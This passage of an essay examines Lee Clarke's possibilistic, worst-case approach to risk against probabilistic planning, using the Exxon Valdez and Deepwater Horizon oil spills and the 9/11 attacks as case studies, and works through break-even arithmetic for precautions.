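# Possibilistic thinking and worst-case planning: from disaster sociology to AI catastrophe

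## The case for planning against what can happen

Possibilistic thinking is a way of reasoning about danger that starts from what could happen and how bad it would be, and takes up likelihood only afterwards. The term is the American sociologist Lee Clarke's. He set it against probabilistic thinking, in which people judge a danger by how likely it is, usually together with how much harm it would do. Clarke thinks that governments and companies lean too heavily on probabilities and so prepare badly for rare catastrophes. His critics answer that a planner who starts from the worst that could happen will find no place to stop. The quarrel has run through planning for oil spills, terrorism and nuclear accidents, and it now runs through arguments about advanced AI. (Mathematicians have a "possibility theory" too, which is a different subject.)

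Clarke's field, disaster sociology, studies how people and organizations behave before, during and after floods, fires, epidemics and explosions. Its findings often contradict common belief. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke* (University of Chicago Press), Clarke says more than five decades of research have shown panic to be so rare that the word is useless for describing what people do. *Disaster Sociologists Study What Went Wrong in the Response to the Hurricanes* (Glenn, 2005) reports that the field also holds that most communities can largely heal themselves. *Disasters do not necessarily affect minorities disproportionately* (Newswise, 2005), which announced a talk by Clarke, notes that the poor, women and non-whites often suffer most, though race, class and gender do not account for everything. Clarke, now professor emeritus at Rutgers University, has written about civil defense, evacuation,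 risk communication and asteroids. His earlier book *Mission Improbable* is about what he calls fantasy documents, emergency plans that reassure people but could not work.

### Why rare disasters get too little thought

In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) disputes the usual view that it is irrational to worry about improbable events, such as plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. He wants people to ask what happens if the power grid goes down for six months, or how many might die if a chemical plant explodes. In one of his more extreme scenarios, an object from space explodes over Karachi with the force of a five-megaton bomb during a dispute between Pakistan and India. Pakistani officers mistake it for an Indian attack, and a five-minute nuclear war follows.

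Planners use "worst case" to mean the most harmful outcome they are willing to consider, which is not always the most harmful one possible. Clarke uses the term loosely. Reviewing his book in Christianity Today's *What, Me Worry?* (2006), John Wilson complained that it covers anything from the loss of the airship Hindenburg to the extinction of the human race, and that "a notion so elastic has little purchase." The complaint is fair, because preparing for an airship fire has little in common with preparing for extinction.

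The argument against relying on probabilities begins with averages. The average height of a thousand adults hardly changes when one more is added, but deaths from a single epidemic or industrial accident can exceed the total from all earlier events on record. "How could we talk about a normal distribution of extreme events?" Clarke asks in a passage of his book quoted in idiolect's blog post *Probability/Possibility* (2005). He made the same point to scholars in *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), writing that large disasters do not give us a meaningful distribution anywhere near a normal curve.

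Disasters don't follow a normal curve, but statisticians have other distributions, with "fat tails", for quantities whose extreme values occur far more often than a normal curve would allow. Legal Planet's *New Approaches to Analyzing Uncertainty* attributes the problem to modelling practice, since economists and policy analysts often assume that the tail is thin. Better probability models would therefore answer a good part of Clarke's complaint. They wouldn't answer all of it, because the shape of a fat tail depends on the very largest events, and the record holds few or no examples of those.

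Clarke next argues that almost any big disaster, considered alone, is unlikely. "If we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe," he writes. But if a flood has a 1% chance of coming each year, independently of other years, the chance of thirty years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The chance of at least one flood during a thirty-year mortgage is therefore about 26%. The chance of a disaster also rises with the number of dangers. With twenty unrelated dangers, each with a 1% chance a year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one strikes this year, and over thirty years at least one is nearly certain. The blogger at idiolect had noticed that people round an average frequency of less than one down to never, even though some of the events in that class will happen.

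This supports Clarke's claim that the comfort is false more than his explanation of its cause. Adding up small chances is itself probability theory, and the mistake is to look at only one danger and one year at a time. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi (2009) rightly calls it "simplistic and inaccurate" to suggest that probability analysis portrays the future as safe. His wider attack on Clarke belongs with the discussion of the millennium bug.

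Clarke gives a sociological explanation for why officials look no further than a low probability. In Carlin Romano's summary of the book, people think about worst cases every day in their own lives, but once "elites and institutions" set policy, probabilists dominate and often dismiss everyone else as irrational. Clarke holds that governments and institutions almost always have a vested interest in reassuring people. An agency that cites a low probability can leave money unspent and still appear to be in control.

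Incentives can also encourage too much precaution. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued against Clarke's style of reasoning in his essay *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). In a comment on it, a reader named Lamont Granquist wrote that staff at his workplace who thought of a worst case and guarded against it had done their job and were secure in it, while nobody was blamed for the wasted effort and delays. Both accounts are believable, and which one applies in a given organization presumably depends on who bears the burden of precautions and who is blamed for disasters.

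### What a small chance is worth

Clarke thinks probabilists forget that rarity doesn't make a disaster smaller. In an interview by Howard (2005), *Disaster Could Have Been Far Worse, Says Sociologist*, he explained probabilism as the view that if the chance of something is really low, "you don't really need to worry about that very much." Few risk analysts would describe their own approach that way, because their standard measure, expected loss, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

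Sandman (2004), in *Worst Case Scenarios*, imagines a technology that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people. Its expected death toll is ten, so by this measure it is as bad as a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten thousand, or one that is sure to kill ten. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, adds that nobody thinks this way. Normal people figure that the first technology will probably kill no one but might kill ten million, and "the number ten has nothing to do with it!" They find it hard to keep both the size and the rarity in mind, so angry or frightened people focus on the size and apathetic people focus on the rarity. Clarke's advice to look at the consequences corrects for apathy, but it may well be the wrong advice for people who are already frightened.

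Expected loss is also useful where nobody knows the probability well. Suppose that a precaution costs C, that the disaster would cost L, and that the precaution would prevent a share r of that loss. Let p be the chance of the disaster over the period for which the precaution lasts. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the planner pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth its cost when

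C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to C < prL. Dividing by rL gives the break-even probability, the lowest probability of disaster at which the precaution is worth what it costs:

p = C / (rL).

Suppose a $10 million emergency plan would cut the loss from a $50 billion disaster by a fifth, saving $10 billion. The plan breaks even if the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If the plan stays usable for ten years, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year is enough.

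The planner no longer has to know p, only whether it lies above or below that line, which is often easy to judge for a cheap precaution against an enormous loss. Much of what is persuasive in Clarke rests on this arithmetic. But advocates of preparation tend to overlook that r matters just as much as L. If the same plan would prevent only 1% of the loss, it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 50. If it would prevent less than 0.02%, it costs more than it saves even when the disaster is certain. A fantasy document, with r at zero, is not worth its cost however large the catastrophe.

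The cost of planning includes whatever else the money and attention could have done. In a notice of *Worst Cases*, the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* asked, "How many other priorities should we shelve in doing so?" Clarke acknowledged the problem, telling Howard that acting on a possibilistic approach "is going to cost us." Planning for several disasters together can reduce the cost. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, pointed out that many improbable disasters are similar and require the same equipment and training, so a measure too expensive for any one of them may be worth buying for the whole class. In the example, ten unrelated disasters, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, give a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one will happen. If the $10 million plan works equally well against all ten, and each would do the same damage, it breaks even.

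This all assumes that the planner can tell whether p is above or below the break-even point. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, planners can name the outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. If expert guesses run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 and the break-even point is 1 in 1,000, the planner still cannot tell which side p is on. Making up a number does not help. A commenter on Schneier's essay, writing as "kangaroo", thought that an invented distribution was worse than admitted ignorance, citing the elegant formulas banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis.

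Under the maximin rule, a planner chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is a loss of $50 billion without the plan and $40.01 billion with it, so the planner buys the plan. The planner would buy it at any price up to $10 billion. At $10 billion, the break-even formula gives p = 1, so following maximin here amounts to treating the disaster as certain.

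The precautionary principle is looser. Its versions share the idea that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protecting against it. Furedi quotes Stern and Wiener's version: "uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible risks." This rules out one excuse for waiting but doesn't settle how much to spend, on what, or who should pay. Clarke calls the principle "quintessentially worst case thinking", but he thinks its best use may be a modest one, making policy-makers consider unexpected interactions and unintended consequences.

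### Complement or replacement

Clarke's own statements mostly support a modest reading of his argument, that planners should think about possibilities as well as probabilities, rather than the stronger reading that possibilities should take over. He grants in the book that we do need probabilistic thinking, and one of his closing recommendations is to use it wisely. In the 2008 paper, possibilistic thinking is meant to "complement" the probabilistic kind, and it highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". When Howard asked whether constantly imagining the worst would leave people paralyzed by fear, Clarke answered, "I'm not suggesting that we throw out probabilism, only that we have a balance."

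Critics usually attack the strong reading. Schneier describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty", which is how maximin worked in the example. He objects that this is only half of a cost-benefit analysis, that it unfairly asks people who propose something to prove a nightmare impossible, and that it can justify any position and its opposite. For example, a new nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity and fall into chaos. If airlines fly near volcanic ash, planes may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs may arrive too late for transplant patients. One of his readers, Carlo Graziani, remarked that the first and third objections are the same, and he seems to be right. An option always loses if planners consider only its worst case, and once they also consider the worst case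 of the alternative, they have to ask how likely each one is.

These criticisms don't apply to someone who weighs consequences and likelihood together, as Clarke says he wants to do. But he invited some of them by telling a reporter, about a plane in trouble, that "it's not the probabilities that matter, it's the possibilities," which makes him sound like an opponent of probability. Advice to "balance" the two also gives little guidance. Clarke saw that possibilistic thinking needs discipline. His book discusses how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one, and the 2008 paper proposes conceptual tools for the purpose. The discussion of particle colliders covers tests that others have tried for deciding which possibilities count.

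The modest reading's weakness is instead that almost nobody disagrees with it. Analysts who use expected loss already take consequences into account. To add something, Clarke needs a case in which his approach recommends a sensible action that careful use of probabilities would not. His two favorite examples are meant to be such cases.

One of Clarke's examples is life insurance. Buyers will probably not die today, he told the University of Chicago Press, but in effect they are betting the insurer that they will, and we call people irresponsible for going without it. Suppose a parent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year and pays $700 for $500,000 of cover. The expected payout is $500, so the parent loses $200 on average. Clarke is right that buying the policy isn't foolish, but economists have long had an explanation: a dollar matters more to a family that has lost its income than to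 one that has not. If outcomes are weighted by their probability and by how much they matter to the family, a measure called expected utility, the purchase can make sense. Insurers also set premiums from death rates, and the same parent would sensibly refuse to pay $100,000 a year. Explaining the purchase therefore takes more than expected loss in money, but it doesn't require possibilistic thinking.

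Air travel supports Clarke's case even less. People board planes because they know that a crash is extremely unlikely, and they also know how a grave failure at cruising height is likely to end. Clarke counts the second thought as possibilistic. But once a plane is in trouble, the probability of a crash is no longer tiny, so passengers naturally turn their attention to what a crash would mean. Life vests and exit drills on an ordinary flight take little money or time and might save many lives, so the break-even calculation justifies them too.

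His better examples are Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001, for which there was nothing like an insurer's table of death rates. He likes to quote the political scientist Scott Sagan: "Things that have never happened before happen all the time." He asks who would now say that we should have ignored such events. Probably no one would, but he is asking after they happened. A planner has to choose beforehand among many possible unprecedented disasters, most of which will never happen, without the help of hindsight. These cases do show how much harder the problem gets when there is no record of past events to estimate from.

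### The list nobody has

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked out a more formal version of the complaint by the 1950s. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) restates it for risk analysts. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, so an analyst needs a complete list of outcomes to assign them properly. Nobody has such a list, because some dangers already exist but are hidden, and others will arise only later, sometimes because of the decision the analysis was meant to inform. This problem goes further than Knightian uncertainty, under which planners can at least name what might happen.

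Risk analysts have long known about the problem. In 1981, in the first full paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic whose only worry was the scenarios missing from the analyst's list, "those you haven't thought of." They proposed adding a catch-all category for everything else. Shackle had the same device, which he called the residual hypothesis, but he thought it an "insidious fallacy" that the device could solve the problem by itself. The analyst still has to decide how much probability to assign to the residual, and has no basis for deciding because no evidence bears on events that nobody has described.

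Suppose a port authority lists the likely causes of its next long closure and gives storms 60%, strikes 35% and anything else 5%. Then someone describes a way to disable the cranes through their software, and the authority gives that about 15%. The residual held only five points, so at least ten more have to come off storms and strikes, though nobody has learned anything new about either. Officials may then pay less attention to storms because their share has dropped, even though storms are no rarer than before. Derbyshire worries about this, and thinks it more likely because people tend to make the residual too small. For example, the chance people give to being late tomorrow is lower than the sum of the chances they would give to oversleeping, traffic, meeting a friend on the way and so on.

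Learning from experience does not solve this problem either. Derbyshire borrows the example of a woman drawing balls from an urn that she believes holds only red and black ones. She revises her estimate of the mix using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Then she draws a yellow ball. She had given yellow a probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by that prior probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. She has to start again with a new list of colors, and do the same whenever she draws another color she hadn't listed.

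Shackle's solution was to measure disbelief. The decision-maker scores how much each outcome would surprise her, for example from 0 for perfectly possible to 10 for impossible. The scores do not need to add up to a fixed total, so she can add a new danger without changing the other scores. For each option, she then considers the gain and the loss that most hold her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's illustration, an entrepreneur considers a $5,000 investment. The loss that strikes him most is $10,000, with a surprise score of about 3, and the gain is $25,000, with a score of about 4. He compares this pair with the pairs for his other options and chooses the option whose trade-off he likes best.

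This argument helps Clarke by showing that nobody knows enough to draw up a complete table of risks with a total at the bottom. It is much weaker against the break-even calculation, because a planner deciding on a flood plan needs only two possibilities, "there is a great flood" and "there is no great flood", and those make a complete list. Derbyshire considers an objection of this sort, that one can give a single event a probability without listing the rest. He allows that it "may be so", but replies that such a probability still rests on present knowledge. That is true, but any decision to build against a flood rests on present knowledge too. The missing list matters more when the precaution itself may have effects that nobody foresees, because those effects belong in C and the planner cannot include them.

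Scores of potential surprise are psychological, and what holds one person's attention may not interest another, so two planners who disagree have no common measure for settling the matter. Schneier found the same defect in worst-case thinking generally. Derbyshire admits that policy-makers will stop listening to a planner who defines the possible too broadly. Derbyshire also does not offer the theory as a replacement for risk analysis, which agrees with the modest reading of Clarke.

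Shackle's argument is more useful for deciding what kind of preparation to buy than how much. The economist John Kay recalls an underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who told him that a Japanese earthquake didn't threaten the market because everyone there knew one would come. The threat came from "the risks we never imagined." Nobody can write a detailed plan for those, but reserve funds and people with the training and authority to improvise would help with many of them. This fits Clarke's advice to move resources to the local level.

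It may also help to ask explicitly for surprises. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire et al., 2025) describes an experiment with scenario planning, a method for thinking through alternative futures. Participants took "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", so asking for plausible futures did little to stretch their thinking. Participants who had to name surprising values gave more extreme ones than those who had to name values that were extreme yet still probable.

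## The Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the supertanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, on the south coast of Alaska. It was carrying more than 50 million gallons of crude oil and spilled nearly 11 million (about 260,000 barrels), most of it before dawn. Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, collecting documents and interviewing officials. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke (1989) set out to explain how so many organizations could have plans for a large spill and still be able to do so little about this one.

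At least five contingency plans applied to the Sound. Clarke concentrated on the plan of Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the trans-Alaska pipeline and its tanker terminal at Valdez for seven oil companies. Alyeska had committed to respond first to any spill in the Sound. Its plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. The plan included two scenarios for tanker spills, and the larger one filled two pages.

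| | 4,000-barrel scenario | 200,000-barrel scenario | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 8 knots | 5 knots | Calm at first, then over 70 miles an hour on the third day |
| Waves | Under 2 feet | Under 2 feet | "Calm as glass" until the storm |
| Boom (floating barrier) | Around ship and shore within 3 hours | At the ship within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Dispersant | On site in 9 to 17 hours | No time given | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
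| Coordination | Flawless | Flawless | Days of confusion over who was in charge |
| Oil recovered at sea and on shore | 62.5% | 65% | With dispersal and burning included, about 1.5% before the storm |

Alyeska expected to recover a slightly larger share of a spill fifty times as big. On the night of the spill, the only barge that could carry boom to the ship had not been loaded, and loading it took ten hours.

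Clarke emphasizes the fair weather in both scenarios, but the Sound had weather about as good as the plan assumed for nearly three days, and crews still dealt with hardly any of the oil. The spill was already too large for them to handle when the storm ended any remaining chance. The calm also hindered the use of dispersants, chemicals that break oil into fine drops, because they need waves to mix them in. The first test failed for lack of waves. Alyeska's large scenario relied on flat water for its skimmers and on dispersants or burning to keep oil off the beaches, so two of its main tools worked best in different weather.

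### Why regulators approved it

Alaska's own rules help explain why Alyeska was equipped only for a small spill. From 1981, a terminal operator had to estimate the spill "most likely to occur" and keep enough equipment to clean it up within 48 hours. Alyeska's consultants put the most likely spill at 1,000 to 2,000 barrels, and the company kept enough equipment for a spill of that size. State officials insisted that the plan also include a scenario for a large spill. Alyeska objected but added a two-page scenario, calling such a spill "highly unlikely" in the second sentence. The state approved the plan in 1987, although Alyeska had not increased its stocks of equipment to match the larger scenario.

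Alyeska's planners had no experience of a successful response to a big spill, because nobody had. According to Clarke, in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010), they took assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed water, where crews can succeed, and applied them to a large spill with little change. He suggests counting a 20% recovery as a success and says no response on open water has ever managed it. (He was more careful with the plan's figures in 1989. His 2010 account mentions an 8.4-million-gallon spill and then a two-month cleanup that recovers 94% of the oil on shore, but those last two figures belong to the 4,000-barrel scenario.)

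"Highly unlikely" understated the risk in the company's own estimate. In 1986 Alyeska had told the state to expect a 200,000-barrel spill once every 241 years on average. Over the terminal's planned life of thirty years, the chance of such a spill was therefore about 12%.

The long record of safe voyages was also weak evidence of safety. *A Report to the President*, which the transportation secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency delivered in May 1989, blamed complacency after more than 8,700 successful shipments. If each voyage had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disastrous spill, a run of 8,700 safe voyages would still occur about 18% of the time, and at the traffic of those years the Sound would average one disaster roughly every seven years.

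A planner who took these probabilities seriously would have prepared for a big spill. Clarke partly concedes this, noting that the chance of one is low for any single voyage but fairly high for the Alaskan oil business as a whole. In a footnote, he also credits formal risk assessment with explicitly considering severity as well as likelihood. The Exxon Valdez spill is therefore good evidence that organizations neglect large consequences, but weaker evidence that they need an alternative to probabilistic thinking, because Alyeska did its probabilistic thinking badly.

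### Three barriers to foresight

Clarke thinks the obvious explanation, greed, is insufficient. Planning costs money and Alyeska wanted to keep its costs down, but state regulators and the Coast Guard accepted the plan as well. By his own account, though, the state drew 85% of its budget from oil, so it had a financial interest too. Clarke instead proposes three barriers to foresight.

Another barrier he describes is professional heuristics, the rules of thumb experts use to judge danger. Experts in Alaska shared a "disqualification heuristic", by which they disregarded bad news, such as the possibility of oil on miles of coastline, and emphasized the good news of twelve years without a major accident. When Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard heard about the grounding, he called it impossible, because "we have the perfect system." Alyeska had been confident enough in the early 1980s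 to disband its dedicated oil spill team and give the work to people with other duties.

Over-organization occurs when the routines that make organizations good at ordinary work also make them clumsy in a rare emergency. The official plans assigned roles to more than a dozen agencies, yet for several days none of them moved to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, which the small scenario had crews booming off within six hours. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. Clarke credits their freedom from bureaucracy, but he leaves out that organization also helped. On the fourth day, the state's environment commissioner brought the fishers together with Exxon and the Coast Guard, after which the hatcheries got priority for the available boom.

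Clarke uses the term "spurious consensus" for officials' mistaking the public's silence for agreement. Alaskans had fought over the pipeline in the 1970s, and officials assumed that the argument had settled the risks of the tankers as well. Clarke found no serious public debate about tanker spills. Of his barriers, this one seems to me the most important for deciding which catastrophes deserve preparation, because people can reasonably choose to live with a danger only if somebody has told them about it.

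His remedies are moderate. He wants organizations to seek out critics who don't depend on them and to use realistic worst-case scenarios. He concedes that a true worst case in the Sound would leave everybody unable to act, so there would be nothing to plan. He asks planners to assume some bad weather and some confusion instead. That is a sensible limit, although he gives no rule for setting it.

### Fantasy documents and the Shoreham plant

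In the public library at Valdez, Clarke found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Later, in Anchorage, he told a man who had worked in the oil industry that its plans read "like fantasy documents". Clarke built a theory on the phrase in *Mission Improbable* (1999). The makers of a fantasy document present it as a real promise, although they lack both the experience and the means to keep it. They use it to persuade regulators, the public and often themselves that the danger is under control.

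According to a review by the sociologist Mauro Guillén (2001), planners produce such a document by claiming that a disaster they barely understand resembles one they know well, and then reusing the plan for the familiar one. An electric utility, for example, repairs storm damage all the time, so it models its plan for a nuclear accident on its plans for natural disasters. In an extreme case, the U.S. Postal Service's plan for nuclear war specified who would replace whom in case of death, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

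Clarke's other main example is the nuclear plant at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island. According to *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* (Zorpette, 1987), there was no standard plan before 1979 for moving people away from a nuclear accident, because a leak bad enough to require one seemed too improbable. The accident at Three Mile Island changed that, and the Long Island Lighting Company was left with a $5 billion plant and no approved evacuation plan. It would have had to move hundreds of thousands of people off a crowded island, with the help of emergency workers who might reasonably have gone to look after their own families instead.

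Suffolk County, which opposed the plant, refused to take part. After federal agencies scheduled an exercise for February 1986, the county made it a crime to play a state or county official in it, and the agencies arranged for federal employees to play those roles. An exercise with stand-ins can't show much about whether the real officials would cooperate.

After the owners of the Shoreham plant had given it up, Clarke and Perrow argued that organizations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to outsiders, and that this helps explain why they fail to learn. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, was not neutral, since his CV lists consulting and testimony for the county's campaign against Shoreham. The case is also weaker evidence than the Alaska spill, because nobody ever had to carry out the evacuation.

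Guillén's main criticism of the book is that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or do harm. Guillén suspects they do harm, because people who believe in a plan may do less to prevent an accident. Freudenburg (1991), in *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks*, similarly argues that people tend to manage a system less carefully when they think its risks are low. If so, a fantasy document raises the probability of a disaster as well as failing to reduce the loss. The Coast Guard did cut back its monitoring of tankers near Valdez before 1989, but budget cuts and twelve years without a major spill could have caused that even without Alyeska's plan.

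### Checking a plan

A reader without technical training can still ask some useful questions of an emergency plan.

- Has anyone done what it promises? The largest tanker spill that Alyeska had dealt with was 1,700 barrels. In 1982 a state inspector, going by the company's past spills, had called the recovery rates in an earlier edition of the plan 80% too high.
- Would it work on a bad day? Alyeska set both scenarios in midsummer, when Alaska hardly gets dark. The ship struck the reef at night in March, with snow on the docks and ice in the water.
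- Does it need everyone to agree at once? The large scenario depended on prompt permission to spray dispersants and burn oil, and several agencies had a say in that.
- Has anyone tested it at something near full size? In a drill in November 1986, Alyeska's crews chased floating oranges in place of oil. The company had said beforehand that it would not interrupt tanker traffic for the exercise.

These questions can be too strict. No plan for an unprecedented disaster can pass the first, and regulators will not spill 200,000 barrels of oil to test a plan. A plan that fails them may still be worth having if its makers promise correspondingly less.

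### Was it a good plan badly carried out?

Many people in Alaska thought the strategy was sound but poorly executed. They could point to the unloaded barge, the wasted days of calm weather and how reluctant everyone at the scene was to make decisions. One official told Clarke it was as if the pilot of a 737 had lost an engine and radioed the airline's chief executive to ask what to do.

Alyeska's defense was almost the opposite. In testimony from August 1989, now in the Alaska Legislature's files, its vice president Theo Polasek argued that the crews had done more than the plan required, but that nobody could have contained a spill 175 times as large as the one Alyeska had equipped for. He maintained that the plan's scenarios were illustrations, not promises, and that the large-spill scenario openly predicted oil on the beaches. He also blamed officials for delay. Alyeska sent its written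 request to use dispersant at 8:42 on the first morning but did not receive final approval until the evening of the third day.

The delay cannot have mattered much. At the plan's ratio of one gallon of dispersant to twenty of oil, the 4,000 gallons on hand would have treated less than 1% of the spill. Even the 50,000 gallons that Alyeska asked to use would have treated about 9%. Polasek himself concluded that nothing the company did or failed to do on the first day would have made a significant difference. This rules out the view that a good plan was badly carried out, and it is very hard to reconcile with a scenario in which crews recover 65% of the oil. The company's defense agrees with Clarke's accusation on the main point.

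Polasek is more persuasive about the resources that the planning provided. Alyeska had emergency centers in Valdez and Anchorage, contractors and cooperatives to call, and within a day more than twice the 11,000 feet of boom that the plan required. In January 1989 it had recovered about 95% of a 1,700-barrel spill from the tanker Thompson Pass, although boom already surrounded that ship when it leaked. In March, the great success was pumping most of the remaining 42 million gallons off the stranded Exxon Valdez, which kept 80% of the cargo out of the Sound. Alyeska had left that operation out of its large-spill scenario because it depended too much on circumstances. The ships, pumps and trained people were more useful than the written plan, which fits the view that preparation for surprises should mostly provide the means to improvise.

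Any response could have done only so much, and the break-even formula can roughly estimate what that was worth. Companies spent about $1.5 billion on the cleanup. With a 12% chance of such a spill over thirty years, equipment that saved a fifth of that sum would have been worth about $36 million, excluding the harm to wildlife and fisheries. A Coast Guard study found that a double hull could have reduced the spill by up to 60%. If costs had fallen in proportion, protection that good across the whole tanker trade would have been worth three times as much.

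The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, reporting in January 1990, likewise put prevention first because cleanup methods were "primitive and inadequate". By then, regulators had required two escort vessels for every loaded tanker and equipment that could recover 10,000 barrels a day. Even if the oil did not spread, recovering another spill the size of the Exxon Valdez's at that rate would take 26 days, so the escorts were probably the more useful measure.

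### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. BP's well below it took 87 days to control and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil, according to National Geographic (2011). That is nearly nineteen times what the Exxon Valdez spilled.

While the oil was still flowing, Clarke predicted that nobody would recover even 20% of it. He thought it highly likely that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water. If he was right, the company had never truly tested its blowout preventer (the device meant to seal a runaway well) at depth and had never modeled anything close to a worst case. He admitted that he did not yet have the details. He told Grist that no effective response to a large spill on the open sea exists, and that anyone writing an honest worst-case plan would have to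 admit this. He also recalled that after he gave a conference talk on fantasy documents, a stranger quietly told him that he had a point, but "we kind of have to pretend" that a response is possible.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster later confirmed the broad charge. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the commission's staff found that industry and government had been completely unprepared for a major catastrophe and had put too little money into containment technology. The commission's main conclusions, issued in January 2011, were that the blowout was preventable and that its immediate causes were identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean (Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). Those findings fit Clarke's suspicions about BP but don't establish his specific guess about the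 blowout preventer.

The commission disagreed with Clarke about whether preparation could have helped, and held that industry and government "can and must be prepared" for such risks. Its staff were impressed by the response to the blowout, in which engineers worked on several ways to stop the well at the same time. If engineers could develop those methods during the emergency, they could have developed some of them earlier. Clarke may still be right that crews can't collect most of the oil once it is on the open sea, but his pessimism about cleanup doesn't apply to closing a well.

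In a passage quoted in Oil Change International's *Spill panel slams White House; warns over Arctic drilling*, the commission also suggested that public discussion of worst-case discharge figures might have made the early response more urgent.

The reforms that followed the Exxon Valdez spill worked for the kind of accident that prompted them. The *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill* credits the response system set up in 1990 with handling about 1,500 spills a year effectively, but found its planning deficient for an uncontrolled offshore well. Terry Garcia, a member of the commission, told National Geographic that tankers had become safer while industry and government, "like an army always preparing for the last war," failed to anticipate other risks. The risk of a blowout was easy to foresee, because another well in the Gulf had blown out in 1979 after its blowout preventer also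 failed, and the oil had flowed for nearly ten months.

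## The attacks of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 had no precedent as close as the tanker groundings and well blowouts that oil companies had seen before the disasters in Alaska and the Gulf. Nineteen members of the terrorist network al Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and nearly 3,000 people died. The attacks led to heavy spending on security and helped the American government argue for invading Iraq. They are a good test of how much it helps to imagine a catastrophe in advance.

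### What officials had imagined

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's July 2004 report, identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The chapter contains plenty of evidence that people had thought of using an airliner as a weapon, although "failure of imagination", which became the most famous of the four findings, suggests that nobody had.

In 1995 an accomplice of the man behind the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center told Philippine police that the two had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans wanted to fly a plane into one of the World Trade Center's towers. A month later, a source who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either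 of the 1998 reports.

That same year Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief (not the sociologist), ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and had no mechanism for doing that. The exercise ended without a solution. NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, prepared for hijacked planes coming from overseas. Its planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

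In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of a few main ways Osama bin Laden's followers might hijack a plane. They judged it unlikely because hijackers who die cannot bargain for the release of prisoners.

The commissioners wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Since Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, and the Commission reduced them to four steps:

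1. Think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where possible.
4. Build defenses against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that give earlier warning.

The commissioners believed that this exercise, applied to aircraft, would soon have shown that the terrorists' hardest problem was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school. CIA leaders received a briefing on him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody was watching for flight training and no warning followed.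 The Commission concluded that the methods had not failed, because they "were not really tried".

This makes possibilistic thinking part of routine office work. It is more useful than a general appeal to imagination because it gives someone the job of looking for something specific.

### Whose imagination failed?

The sociologist Clarke argues that the attacks were "way beyond the imaginations of regular people" but not beyond those of the intelligence community. He points out that planes had hit buildings before, that engineers had considered what would happen if a Boeing 707 hit the twin towers, and that the intelligence community knew of terrorist plans to use airliners.

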